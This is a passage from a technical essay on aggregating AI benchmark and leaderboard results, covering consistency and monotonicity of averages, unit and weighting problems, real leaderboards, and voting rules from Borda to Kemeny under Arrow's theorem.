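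Nearly equal exposure may not be enough to make the overall ranking agree with the categories. Each extra percentage point of chat in a model's mix raises its overall win rate by about half a point, because its win rate is 51 points higher in chat than in coding. B therefore overtakes A once its share of chat votes is about two percentage points larger than A's. Small differences in exposure could matter on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are separated by a few Elo points.

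Order preservation, which Csató attributes to *Paired comparisons analysis*, builds equal exposure into the demand. It requires aggregation consistency only when the models' numbers of comparisons stand in the same proportions in each category. In symbols, if $d_i$ is the number of comparisons of model *i* in one category and $d'_i$ the number in the other, the proviso is

$$\frac{d_i}{d_j} = \frac{d'_i}{d'_j} \quad \text{for all models } i \text{ and } j$$

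Two models can have different numbers of votes, as long as the ratio between them is the same in every category. If A has 200 votes in chat and 300 in coding, and B has 400 and 600, the ratio is one half in both. In the Simpson example, the ratio is 1 to 9 in chat and 9 to 1 in coding, so order preservation doesn't apply.

To see that win rates satisfy order preservation, note that under the proviso every model has the same number *c* of votes in the second category for each vote in the first. A model with win rates *p* and *p′* then has the pooled rate

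$$\frac{p + c\,p'}{1 + c}$$

The weights are the same for all models, so a model that is ahead in both categories stays ahead.

The proviso excludes reversals that come entirely from the mix of requests, which would otherwise force us to reject the win rate. Any remaining reversal must have another cause, and Csató proved that every self-consistent method allows some of these. When all models have the same number of comparisons within each category, the proviso always holds, so order preservation is the same as aggregation consistency.

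### Should we insist on agreement?

Anyone who would choose A for coding and A for writing seems to have no reason to choose B for a job that involves both. The Simpson example supports this, because A wins more often than B on any given mix of chat and coding. B's overall lead comes from the requests it happened to receive. If a leaderboard counts that lead, a developer can raise a model's rank by getting it easier requests, without improving the model.

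B's 74.9% is defensible as a measure of how often its answers won in practice, if users send each model the work it does best. But it describes how well requests were matched to models, and most people read a leaderboard to find out which model is better.

A more serious objection is that pooled votes can contain information that no single category has. The strength of opponents is the main example. Suppose A, B and two other models, K and L, have these records:

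| Votes won | Coding | Writing | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against K | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| B against K | none held | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| B against L | 7 of 10 | none held | 7 of 10 |
| K against L | 1 of 2 | 90 of 100 | 91 of 102 |

In coding, K and L look equally strong, so B's 7 wins against L count for more than A's 6 against K, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts B ahead by 77 Elo points. In writing, A and B tie. Aggregation consistency therefore requires B to rank above A overall. The pooled fit instead puts A ahead by 119 points, because the writing votes suggest that L is weak, which makes B's coding wins less impressive.

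The pooled fit is right if a single number describes a model's strength in both categories. In that case, the coding ranking was wrong to rate K and L as equal on the evidence of two votes, since a model that beats another 90% of the time would still split two votes with it nearly one time in five. But if coding and writing are separate abilities, the pooled fit is wrong, because L's poor writing has no bearing on B's coding wins.

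I think this objection is weaker than it first appears. If writing votes are evidence about coding strength, the coding ranking should use them too, which would tend to bring it into line with the overall ranking. In the example, the two rankings disagree because the overall fit uses evidence that the coding fit leaves out.

Csató takes the opposite view, arguing that self-consistency is hard to dispute, so we cannot demand aggregation consistency as well. Losing aggregation consistency may be unavoidable when many comparisons are compressed into a single ranking, especially since the comparisons can contain cycles, which a ranking cannot represent. This is a good argument when people will use only the single ranking. It is less persuasive for a leaderboard that also publishes category rankings, because readers who see A ahead of B in every category but behind overall will reasonably ask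 why.

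## Complete score tables, where averages satisfy both demands

A ranking from pooled votes can contradict the category rankings because models receive different mixes of requests and meet different opponents. In a complete score table, every model takes the same tests, so neither difference arises. One can then prove in a few lines that an ordinary weighted average meets both demands.

Let $x_{ik}$ be the score of model *i* on benchmark *k*. Give each benchmark a fixed positive weight $w_k$, with the weights summing to 1. The overall score is

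$$S_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$$

If *i*'s score on benchmark *k* rises by δ, then $S_i$ rises by $w_k\delta$ and the other models' overall scores stay the same. So *i* cannot fall relative to any other model, which is result monotonicity.

For aggregation consistency, let $W_c$ be the total weight of the benchmarks in category *c*, and let $C_{ic}$ be *i*'s weighted average over those benchmarks. The overall score is also the weighted average of the category scores, so

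$$S_i - S_j = \sum_c W_c\,(C_{ic} - C_{jc})$$

If *i* scores at least as high as *j* in every category, no term on the right is negative. If *i* also scores higher in one category, that category's term is positive, so *i* scores higher overall.

Csató's impossibility result concerns rankings based on results against opponents, whose strength must be estimated from the same data. Every model faces the same benchmark, so the scores don't need to be corrected for differences in opponents' strength.

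Besides a complete table, the proof requires weights that don't depend on the scores, and category scores that use the same relative weights as the overall score. The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose coding has one test with 100 questions and another with 900. Model A gets 90% on the short test and 50% on the long one, while model B gets 60% and 70%. If the coding score is the average of the two test scores, A leads 70% to 65%. Writing has a single test of 1,000 questions, and A leads 61% to 60%. But if the overall score is the share of all 2,000 questions answered correctly, B wins 64.5% to 57.5% despite trailing in both categories. An operator can prevent this by computing the overall score from the published category scores.

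Neither demand determines the weights. If A beats B on every benchmark, any positive weights rank A above B. But if B is ahead on even one benchmark, some weights rank B above A, since we can give that benchmark nearly all the weight.

### Averages that ignore the level of aggregation

The weighted mean isn't the only average that works. In 1930 Andrei Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently described a whole family, starting from what an average ought to do. Consider a rule *M* that averages any number of scores and has these properties:

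- it is continuous, so a tiny change in a score makes only a tiny change in the average;
- it is symmetric, so the order in which we list the scores doesn't matter;
- it rises strictly when any score rises;
- the average of equal scores is their common value;
- replacing every score in a block by that block's own average leaves the overall average unchanged.

In symbols, the block condition is

$$M(x_1,\dots,x_k,\,y_1,\dots,y_m) = M(\underbrace{\bar x,\dots,\bar x}_{k},\,y_1,\dots,y_m), \qquad \bar x = M(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

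The Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem, which Marichal and Teheux (2014), in *Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions*, give in its if-and-only-if form, is that a rule has all five properties exactly when

$$M(x_1,\dots,x_n) = f^{-1}\left(\frac{f(x_1)+\cdots+f(x_n)}{n}\right)$$

for some continuous, strictly monotonic function *f*. In other words, we transform the scores, take their ordinary mean and transform back. With $f(x) = x$ this is the arithmetic mean, with $f(x) = \log x$ the geometric mean, and with $f(x) = 1/x$ the harmonic mean.

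The proof relies mainly on the block condition. Given a low score *a* and a high score *b*, each fraction *m*/*n* is assigned the average of *m* copies of *b* and *n* − *m* copies of *a*. This gives a scale from 0 at *a* to 1 at *b*. The block condition ensures that 1/2 and 2/4 are assigned the same score, because a list of two *b*'s and two *a*'s consists of two identical blocks, each with one *b* and one *a*.

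Suppose we average *k* scores at positions $m_1/n, \dots, m_k/n$ on this scale. Repeating the list *n* times doesn't change its average. We can replace the *n* copies of the first score with $m_1$ copies of *b* and $n - m_1$ copies of *a*, since that block has the same average, and do likewise for the other scores. The resulting list has *kn* scores, of which $m_1 + \cdots + m_k$ are *b*'s, so its average lies at position $(m_1 + \cdots + m_k)/kn$, the ordinary mean of the *k* positions. By continuity, the same holds for scores between the marked ones. The function *f* gives each score its position.

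Some of the assumptions are unnecessary. Marichal and Teheux show that the rule about equal scores follows from the others, and Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, prove that continuity does too.

For a leaderboard, the block condition means that the overall score is the same whether an operator averages the individual benchmarks directly or first averages each category and then counts each category average once for every benchmark in it. The median, which *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) gives as an example of a mean outside the family, does not meet this condition. The median of 40, 50 and 90 is 50, but if we replace 50 and 90 with their own median, 70, the median of the three scores becomes 70.

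Every average in the family satisfies both demands, provided the categories use the same $f$ as the overall score. The earlier proof works with $f(x)$ in place of $x$. Benchmarks can also have unequal weights, because giving a benchmark triple weight is the same as listing it three times.

So the two demands don't determine *f*, and *f* can matter a lot. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, gives a stark case from computer benchmarking. Three computers each run two programs of 100 million operations. The first computer takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds, the second takes 10 and 100, and the third takes 20 and 20. Here are their average speeds, in millions of operations per second:

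| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |

All three means are monotone and consistent, but the arithmetic mean ranks the computers in the opposite order from their total times. Smith argues that the ultimate measure of a computer's performance is the time it needs for a given amount of work, so speeds should be averaged with the harmonic mean. Choosing an average therefore requires deciding what it should measure.

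### Averaging by task or by category

Many leaderboards give each category equal weight, however many tasks it contains. Take a benchmark suite with eight coding tasks and two writing tasks, and two models with these averages:

| Model | Coding (8 tasks) | Writing (2 tasks) | Mean over tasks | Mean over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 64 | 70 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 66 | 67.5 |

B is ahead of A when every task counts equally, but A is ahead when every category counts equally. The mean over categories breaks the block condition because it counts the coding average once, while the condition requires counting it eight times.

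This does not breach aggregation consistency, which applies only when the categories agree. Here B leads in coding while A leads in writing. Both columns on the right are weighted means with fixed positive weights. Coding has a weight of 80% in the first and 50% in the second, and the two models would tie at a coding weight of two thirds. A model that led in both categories would also lead in both means.

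The mean over categories depends on how someone draws the category boundaries. Suppose the operator splits coding into two categories, such as debugging and writing new code, and each model has the same average in both. Coding now makes up two of the three categories, and A and B tie at 66.7. Splitting coding into three such categories puts B ahead, 66.25 to 65, even though no model's answers have changed.

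The mean over tasks doesn't depend on category boundaries, but adding several near-copies of a coding task increases the weight of coding. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) criticizes the simple average over datasets as sensitive to redundant datasets and to an imbalance between kinds of task. I don't think either mean is right in general. Equal weight per task makes sense if the designers chose tasks in proportion to how often people need them, but they rarely have. Equal weight per category makes sense if the categories are about equally important.

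An operator can weight categories equally and still get the same overall score whether it is computed from benchmarks or from categories. Each benchmark needs a fixed weight in the total, and each category's weight must be the sum of its benchmarks' weights. In the example, each coding task would get 6.25% and each writing task 25%. Splitting coding into two categories would then leave the overall score unchanged, as long as each task kept its weight.

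### The unit problem

A mean of scores also depends on the units of each benchmark. Computer scientists ran into this problem when they compared machines by dividing each running time by that of a reference machine and averaging the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead.

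One of their examples, which Smith reprints, has three processors and two programs. The first program has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and lower numbers are better. The rows with mean ratios follow from the running times:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 | Y |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 | Z |
| Mean ratio to X | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | X |
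| Mean ratio to Y | 1.4 | 1 | 2.5 | Y |
| Mean ratio to Z | 1.1 | 1.75 | 1 | Z |
| Geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 | Y |
| Mean time | 28 | 38 | 32 | X |

Every processor wins when it is the reference. Dividing by a reference changes the weights of the two programs. When the reference is Y, for example, the ratio of the weights goes from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.6/10 : 0.4/80, or 12 to 1. Each mean ratio is still a weighted mean with positive weights, so it satisfies both demands for any fixed reference.

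With the geometric mean, the choice of reference doesn't affect the order, because dividing all times on one program by a constant divides every processor's geometric mean by a common factor. The other common averages lack this property. If we require only that multiplying *all* scores by a constant multiplies the average by that constant, the only Kolmogorov–Nagumo averages left are the power means, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) discusses in detail. These use $f(x) = x^p$, or the logarithm for *p* = 0. Multiplying the scores on a single benchmark by *c* multiplies that benchmark's weight by $c^p$. The weight stays the same for every *c* only if *p* is 0, which gives the geometric mean.

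Smith objected that the geometric mean gives the same order for every reference, but in this example ranks Y as the fastest processor even though Y takes longest to finish the weighted workload. Smith called it "consistently wrong" and proposed adding up the times first and dividing by a reference afterwards, if at all. This works for running times because seconds are the same unit on every program, and their sum is how long a user waits.

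### What this means for AI scores

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. If the weights are the shares of each kind of task in someone's work, the weighted arithmetic mean of these success rates is the chance that the model succeeds on a task drawn at random from that work. This probability plays a similar role to Smith's total time. The success rates need no further normalisation, and if each benchmark's scores were divided by its best score, the mean would no longer be this probability.

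The geometric mean has its own problems with percentages. A model that scores zero on one benchmark gets zero overall, whatever its other scores, so the strict half of each demand fails. The ranking can also depend on whether we report success rates or error rates. Suppose A scores 99% and 50% on two benchmarks, and B scores 90% and 60%. The geometric mean of the success rates is 70.4% for A and 73.5% for B, so B is better. The error rates are 1% and 50% for A, and 10% and 40% for B. Their geometric means are 7.1% and 20%, so A is much better. The arithmetic mean puts B slightly ahead on both success rates and error rates.

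Benchmarks that use different metrics may have no natural common unit. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that averaging assumes the sizes of score differences are meaningful, and that a few outlier tasks can dominate the result. Standardising each benchmark to create a common unit, by subtracting the listed models' average score and dividing by the standard deviation, can break result monotonicity because the divisor depends on the models' own results.

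Here is an example with ten models:

| Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 75 |
| Each of the other eight | 50 | 50 |

After standardising, A's mean is 0.43 and B's is 0.28, so A is ahead. If A's coding score then rises from 60 to 80 and nothing else changes, the standard deviation in coding more than doubles, from 4.5 to 9.8, which shrinks B's coding deficit along with every other gap. A's mean rises to 0.74, but B's rises to 0.79, so A loses its lead.

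Rescaling each benchmark so that the worst listed model gets 0 and the best gets 1 is less harmful. A model that improves cannot fall relative to another, but its improvement can stretch the range and so change the order of two other models. The safest option is to fix the scale in advance, because the weights are then constant again and the original proof applies. Subtracting a constant, such as the score expected from guessing, does not change the order of arithmetic means, since every model loses the same amount.

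### How current leaderboards average

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted mean with fixed weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories of 25% each:

| Category | Evaluations and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
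| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Each category's weight is the sum of its evaluations' weights, so the total is the same whether it is computed from the evaluations or from the category scores. Individual questions count very unequally. The index uses 40 questions from CritPt, a physics benchmark, and 3,000 from AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination. Given the two evaluations' weights, one CritPt question counts as much as 50 from AA-Omniscience.

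Eight of the nine evaluations produce shares or rates. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces an Elo rating, partly from comparisons between two models' work. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, with limits at both ends. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.75 points on the index's 100-point scale. With a divisor of 1,000, it would be worth 1.5, so the index still has the unit problem, but the divisor doesn't change with the models' results. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's Elo rating in the index when it adds the model, so later comparisons don't change the index.

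A small side effect of freezing is that a model's category scores can stop matching its total. In a gallery of model profiles, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. These scores average 26.05, in line with the official total of 26.0. Raschka warns that the average and the total can differ, because the published Elo rating can change after the index has frozen its copy. The categories and the total would then use different numbers, so a model could narrowly lead another in all four profile scores and still trail in the total.

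The weights have changed several times. In January 2026, the four categories had 25% each. In June, Artificial Analysis raised agentic tasks to 34% and cut the general category to 18%, and in October it returned to equal shares with a different set of evaluations. Both demands hold within each version, but a model's rank can change between versions even if its abilities don't. The company also publishes indexes for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights in these indexes reflect how often each capability appears in real tasks in the field. This is close to the success-rate interpretation above, at least for the components that are success rates.

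LiveBench, a benchmark suite that began in 2024, started with six categories: coding, data analysis, mathematics, reasoning, language and instruction following. It averaged the task scores within each category and then averaged the category scores, using equal weights at both steps. This is the mean over categories from the earlier example, so the result again depends on how the tasks are divided into categories.

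HELM, a collection of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), originally ranked models by mean win rate, but its more recent boards use a mean score. One of these, *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), covers seven Arabic benchmarks and caps each subset at 1,000 randomly chosen questions so that large subsets don't outweigh small ones. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

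HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, shows the unit problem in real data. Its mean score is the plain mean of five results that use four different metrics. These are the five models with the highest means:

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Novel questions | Novel summaries | MRCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 |
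| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 |

The summaries are scored by their overlap with a reference text, and all eleven models on the leaderboard score between 0.110 and 0.176. On HotPotQA, a question-answering task, they range from 0.35 to 0.70. The summaries therefore affect the order far less, even though the two tasks have equal weight. If we divide each column by its highest score, Palmyra X5 moves from fourth place to second, because its lead on MRCR, a retrieval task, now counts for more. The geometric mean also puts it second. With only 100 questions per task, the gaps between second and fourth place could easily be due to chance, but the example shows that the choice of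 units can decide a close order.

Some of the order doesn't depend on units. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1 mini on all five tasks, so any positive weights put it ahead. GPT-4.1 trails Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.002 on MRCR, so some weights would put Gemini ahead. But if the other four tasks were weighted equally, MRCR would need more than 97% of the total weight.

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It calls each dataset a task and groups tasks by type. *MMTEB* (2025), the paper on its multilingual extension, reports the mean over all tasks, the mean for each type, and a mean weighted by type, so readers can compare averaging by task with averaging by category. Each of these means satisfies both demands. But MTEB bases its official order on the Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking by mean win rate. In a developer's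 November 2025 table of ten models, reproduced in CodeSOTA's *Embeddings*, the rows follow the Borda ranking, and the mean over tasks does not fall steadily from top to bottom.

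## Benchmarks as voters, and what mean win rate gives up

A leaderboard can avoid the unit problem by using only the order of the models on each benchmark and ignoring the sizes of the gaps. Each benchmark then acts as a voter who ranks the models, and the operator needs a voting rule to combine these rankings into one. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, have compared such rules since the eighteenth century.

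### Points for places

Under the Borda count, a model gets one point for every model it beats on a benchmark. With *n* models, first place is worth *n* − 1 points and last place nothing, and the overall ranking follows the total over all benchmarks. Dividing every total by *n* − 1 and by the number of benchmarks gives the mean win rate, so both methods produce the same order. (When models tie on a benchmark, the orders can differ, depending on how each method counts ties.)

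The Borda count is monotone. If model A's score on one benchmark rises and it passes three other models there, A gains three points, those three models lose one point each, and the other totals stay the same. So A cannot fall relative to any other model.

It is also aggregation consistent because, like row sums, Borda points add up across categories. This requires complete data, because a model missing from the coding table changes the number of points available there.

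Other point systems work too. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place, such as one point for first place and none for the rest. In the 1970s John Smith (not the Smith who compared computers) and H. P. Young proved that no other rules will do. As Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2016), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, explain, a method of combining rankings is a scoring rule exactly when it has three properties:

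- symmetry: the names of the models and benchmarks don't matter;
- consistency, in the version that applies to every pair of models;
- continuity: if A is ahead of B on one set of benchmarks, enough copies of that set outweigh any other fixed set.

Without continuity, we also get rules that use a second scoring rule to break the ties left by the first.

The main idea of the proof is geometric. We can represent a set of benchmarks as a list of counts, showing how many benchmarks produce each possible ranking of the models. Some lists put model A ahead of model B, and others put B ahead. By consistency, adding two lists that put A ahead gives another that does too. The two kinds of list therefore lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which is equivalent to each ranking giving a fixed number of points for or against A. By symmetry, those points depend only on the places of A and B in the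 ranking. Because the results must form a ranking without cycles, the points must equal the difference between a value for A's place and a value for B's.

The theorem allows some rules that are not monotone. If first place earns 3 points, second place 0 and third place 1, the totals still add up across categories, but a model that climbs from third to second loses a point. Smith showed that a scoring rule is monotone if and only if the points follow the order of the places. An operator who requires both consistency and monotonicity can therefore still choose how many points each place earns, within that order.

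### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has to give something up. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two benchmarks. No method that uses only the benchmarks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
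- Weak Pareto: if every benchmark ranks A above B, A ranks above B overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single benchmark always determines the overall order of every pair that it ranks strictly.

Weak Pareto follows from aggregation consistency if we treat each benchmark as its own category. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) note in *Impartial Rank Aggregation* that the first version of Arrow's theorem assumed monotonicity and required that every ranking be a possible result, where later versions assume Pareto.

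The proof uses groups of benchmarks that can determine the overall order of two models on their own. A group is decisive for A over B if A ranks above B overall whenever the whole group ranks A above B and all other benchmarks rank B above A. Suppose such a group ranks A first, B second and C third, while every other benchmark ranks B above both A and C. A ranks above B overall because the group is decisive, and B ranks above C by Pareto, so A ranks above C. This holds however the other benchmarks order A and C, so by independence, A ranks above C overall whenever the whole group ranks A above C. Repeating the argument extends this result to every pair of models.

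The set of all benchmarks is decisive, by Pareto. Suppose we split any decisive group of two or more benchmarks into two parts. The first part ranks the models A > B > C, the second ranks them B > C > A, and all remaining benchmarks rank them C > A > B. Both parts of the decisive group rank B above C, so B ranks above C overall. If B also ranks above A overall, the second part is decisive, because only it ranks B above A. Otherwise A ranks at least as high as B, and therefore above C, so the first part is decisive, because only it ranks A above C. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can keep splitting until one benchmark is left, and that benchmark is a dictator.

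Mean win rate meets the other four conditions, so it must fail independence of irrelevant alternatives. Most voting systems in use also fail this condition, according to Cembrano and colleagues.

Mean scores depend on the sizes of the gaps between models' scores, so Arrow's theorem does not cover them, and they fail independence as Arrow defined it. But if the benchmark weights are fixed, adding a third model cannot change the order of the first two, because their own scores stay the same. Operators who switch to mean win rate to avoid the unit problem lose this guarantee.

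### How a third model reverses the first two

Suppose that five benchmarks rank models A and B, and the operator then adds C:

| | Before C | After C |
|---|---|---|
| Order on three benchmarks | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on the other two | B, A | B, C, A |
| Borda points | A 3, B 2 | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
| Mean win rate | A 0.6, B 0.4 | B 0.7, A 0.6, C 0.2 |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, even though C loses to B on every benchmark. B gains five points from beating C, while A gains only three.

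The new order is defensible because C falls between B and A on the last two benchmarks, which suggests that A is further behind B there than the first table showed. But this evidence depends on which models are on the list. B's developer could cause the same change by submitting a slightly weaker version of B.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how large such changes could be on eleven leaderboards that used win rates. They kept the top fifth of the models on each leaderboard, then searched for the selection of other models whose addition would most disturb the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the leaderboards, some model could move by at least half the length of the top fifth. Seven of the eleven leaderboards had only 26 models, so their top fifth was about five models and half its length was only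 two places. These are also worst-case results, and new models don't normally arrive in the most disruptive combination.

Leaderboards whose benchmarks disagreed more tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on the measure of change. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because a new model can reverse the order of two others only if the benchmarks disagree about them. If every benchmark ranks A above B, A always has more Borda points, whichever models are added.

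Zhang and Hardt found a stronger relationship, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.96, on seven leaderboards that averaged scores. They added random noise to the answer keys, which shrinks all the gaps between models on a benchmark by the same factor. This is equivalent to reducing the benchmark's weight, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more in these tests. The result therefore concerns the choice of weights, not the effect of adding models.

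Mean win rate does have the advantage of being harder to game than the mean score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the mean score. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the medians were 44.5 and 16, respectively.

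A middling model may have to improve on many more tasks to catch the leader on mean win rate than on mean score. As a rough example, suppose it beats half of the other models on each of 24 tasks, and the leader beats 95% of them. Taking first place on one task raises the middling model's mean win rate by about two percentage points, so it must come first on 22 tasks to catch up. Now suppose models are ranked by mean score, and the middling model scores 50% on every task while the leader averages 75%. If training lifts the middling model's score to 100% on 12 tasks, it draws level.

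### Majorities, Kemeny's rule and elimination

Other voting rules give up something different. *Vote'n'Rank*, a toolkit that *Vote’n’Rank* (2022) describes, lets operators try several of them on their own data.

The simplest method is majority comparison, which puts A above B if more benchmarks rank A above B than the reverse. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives by definition. It is monotone because improving A's results can't reduce the number of benchmarks that rank A above B. It is also consistent for every pair, since a majority in coding and a majority in writing add up to a majority overall. But the pairwise results may not form a ranking.

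Gordienko and colleagues give a real example in *Beyond Arrow*. The voters there are three metrics on a single MMLU subject, Formal Logic, rather than separate benchmarks. Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

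GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three metrics and loses to the other on two, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

The data come from HELM's MMLU leaderboard, which covers 23 models and 57 subjects. For each subject, the researchers took six metrics and searched every set of three for a cycle. They found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. A single cycle is easy to find, since each subject has 20 such sets of metrics and, with 22 models, 1,540 groups of three models to search. A second experiment used smaller, fixed sets of models and a slightly different list of metrics. In that experiment, majority comparison gave a proper ranking in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings. The share fell to 81% when one accuracy metric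 was combined with both time and length.

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most votes, always produces an order. It puts A first in the five-benchmark example above, because A beats both B and C by three benchmarks to two. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only neutral rule that keeps a full ranking shared by all categories and lets the majority decide between any two models in neighbouring places. ("Neutral" means that it treats all models alike.)

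Kemeny's rule is also more stable than the Borda count when the list of models changes. Young showed in *Optimal Group Decisions* that a slightly weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives characterises the rule. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) states a version of the theorem in which removing the model in first or last place never changes the order of the others. Under Kemeny's rule, adding C in last place therefore could not have reversed A and B. A new model that lands in the middle can still change the order of the models around it.

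However, Kemeny's rule is not consistent for individual pairs. Smith and Young's theorem implies that the same is true of any symmetric, continuous rule that respects majorities. Only scoring rules are consistent for every pair, and every scoring rule sometimes fails to rank first a model that beats each of the others by a majority. Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute, and even ten models have 3,628,800 possible orders.

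Elimination rules remove the weakest model, recount and repeat. They can violate monotonicity outright. Suppose 17 benchmarks rank three models, and each round removes the model with the fewest first places:

| Number of benchmarks | Order at first | Order after A improves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

At first A and B each have six first places and C has five, so C drops out. A then beats B by 11 benchmarks to 6. After A improves on the last two benchmarks, B has only four first places and drops out instead of C. C then beats A by 9 to 8, so A loses the lead because it improved. Smith showed that elimination by points is neither monotone nor consistent in general.

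The word "monotone" needs care with rules like these. *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (Woodall, 1997) distinguishes nine forms of monotonicity, many of which are incompatible with Condorcet's principle that a candidate who beats every other candidate by a majority must win.

### When majorities cannot cycle

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must work for every combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. Zhang and Hardt stressed the impossibility, while Gordienko and colleagues asked which patterns in the rankings would remove it.

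The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that, on each metric, models rank lower the further they are from the best one in either direction. For example, if the line runs from small models to large ones, speed might peak at the small end and accuracy near the large end.

With an odd number of metrics, majority comparison then always gives a ranking. If we mark each metric's best model on the line, the model at the middle mark beats all the others. Every metric whose mark is at or to the left of the middle mark ranks the middle model above any model to its right, and these metrics form a majority. The same argument works for models to its left. If we remove the middle model, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked on the same line, so repeating the step produces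 a complete order in which each model beats every model below it.

This order meets Arrow's other conditions, including independence. Three models can be placed on a line only if one of them never comes last, because the model in the middle can't. In the Formal Logic example, each model comes last on one metric, so no line exists. On another subject, Human Aging, an older version of GPT-4 never comes last against a newer version and GPT-3.5. Each of the three leads on a different metric, but the older GPT-4 beats each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

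To see how common this is, the researchers combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, or 41%. Much of this is due to the choice of metrics, since four of the six measured accuracy and differed only in how strictly they matched the text of an answer. When every metric measured accuracy, 411 of 415 combinations were single-peaked on all subjects, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length. Black's guarantee also requires an odd number of metrics, which 975 of the 1,426 combinations had. With an even number, there are still no cycles, but ties can prevent a consistent order.

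Rankings are less often single-peaked when more models are compared. With three metrics, the share of individual subjects with single-peaked rankings fell from 93% for three models to 23% for nine, and a public leaderboard may have hundreds of models. When seven older machine-learning methods were compared on 80 datasets, using one accuracy metric and two measures of speed, none of the datasets had single-peaked rankings. Majority comparison still produced a ranking on 40 of them, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

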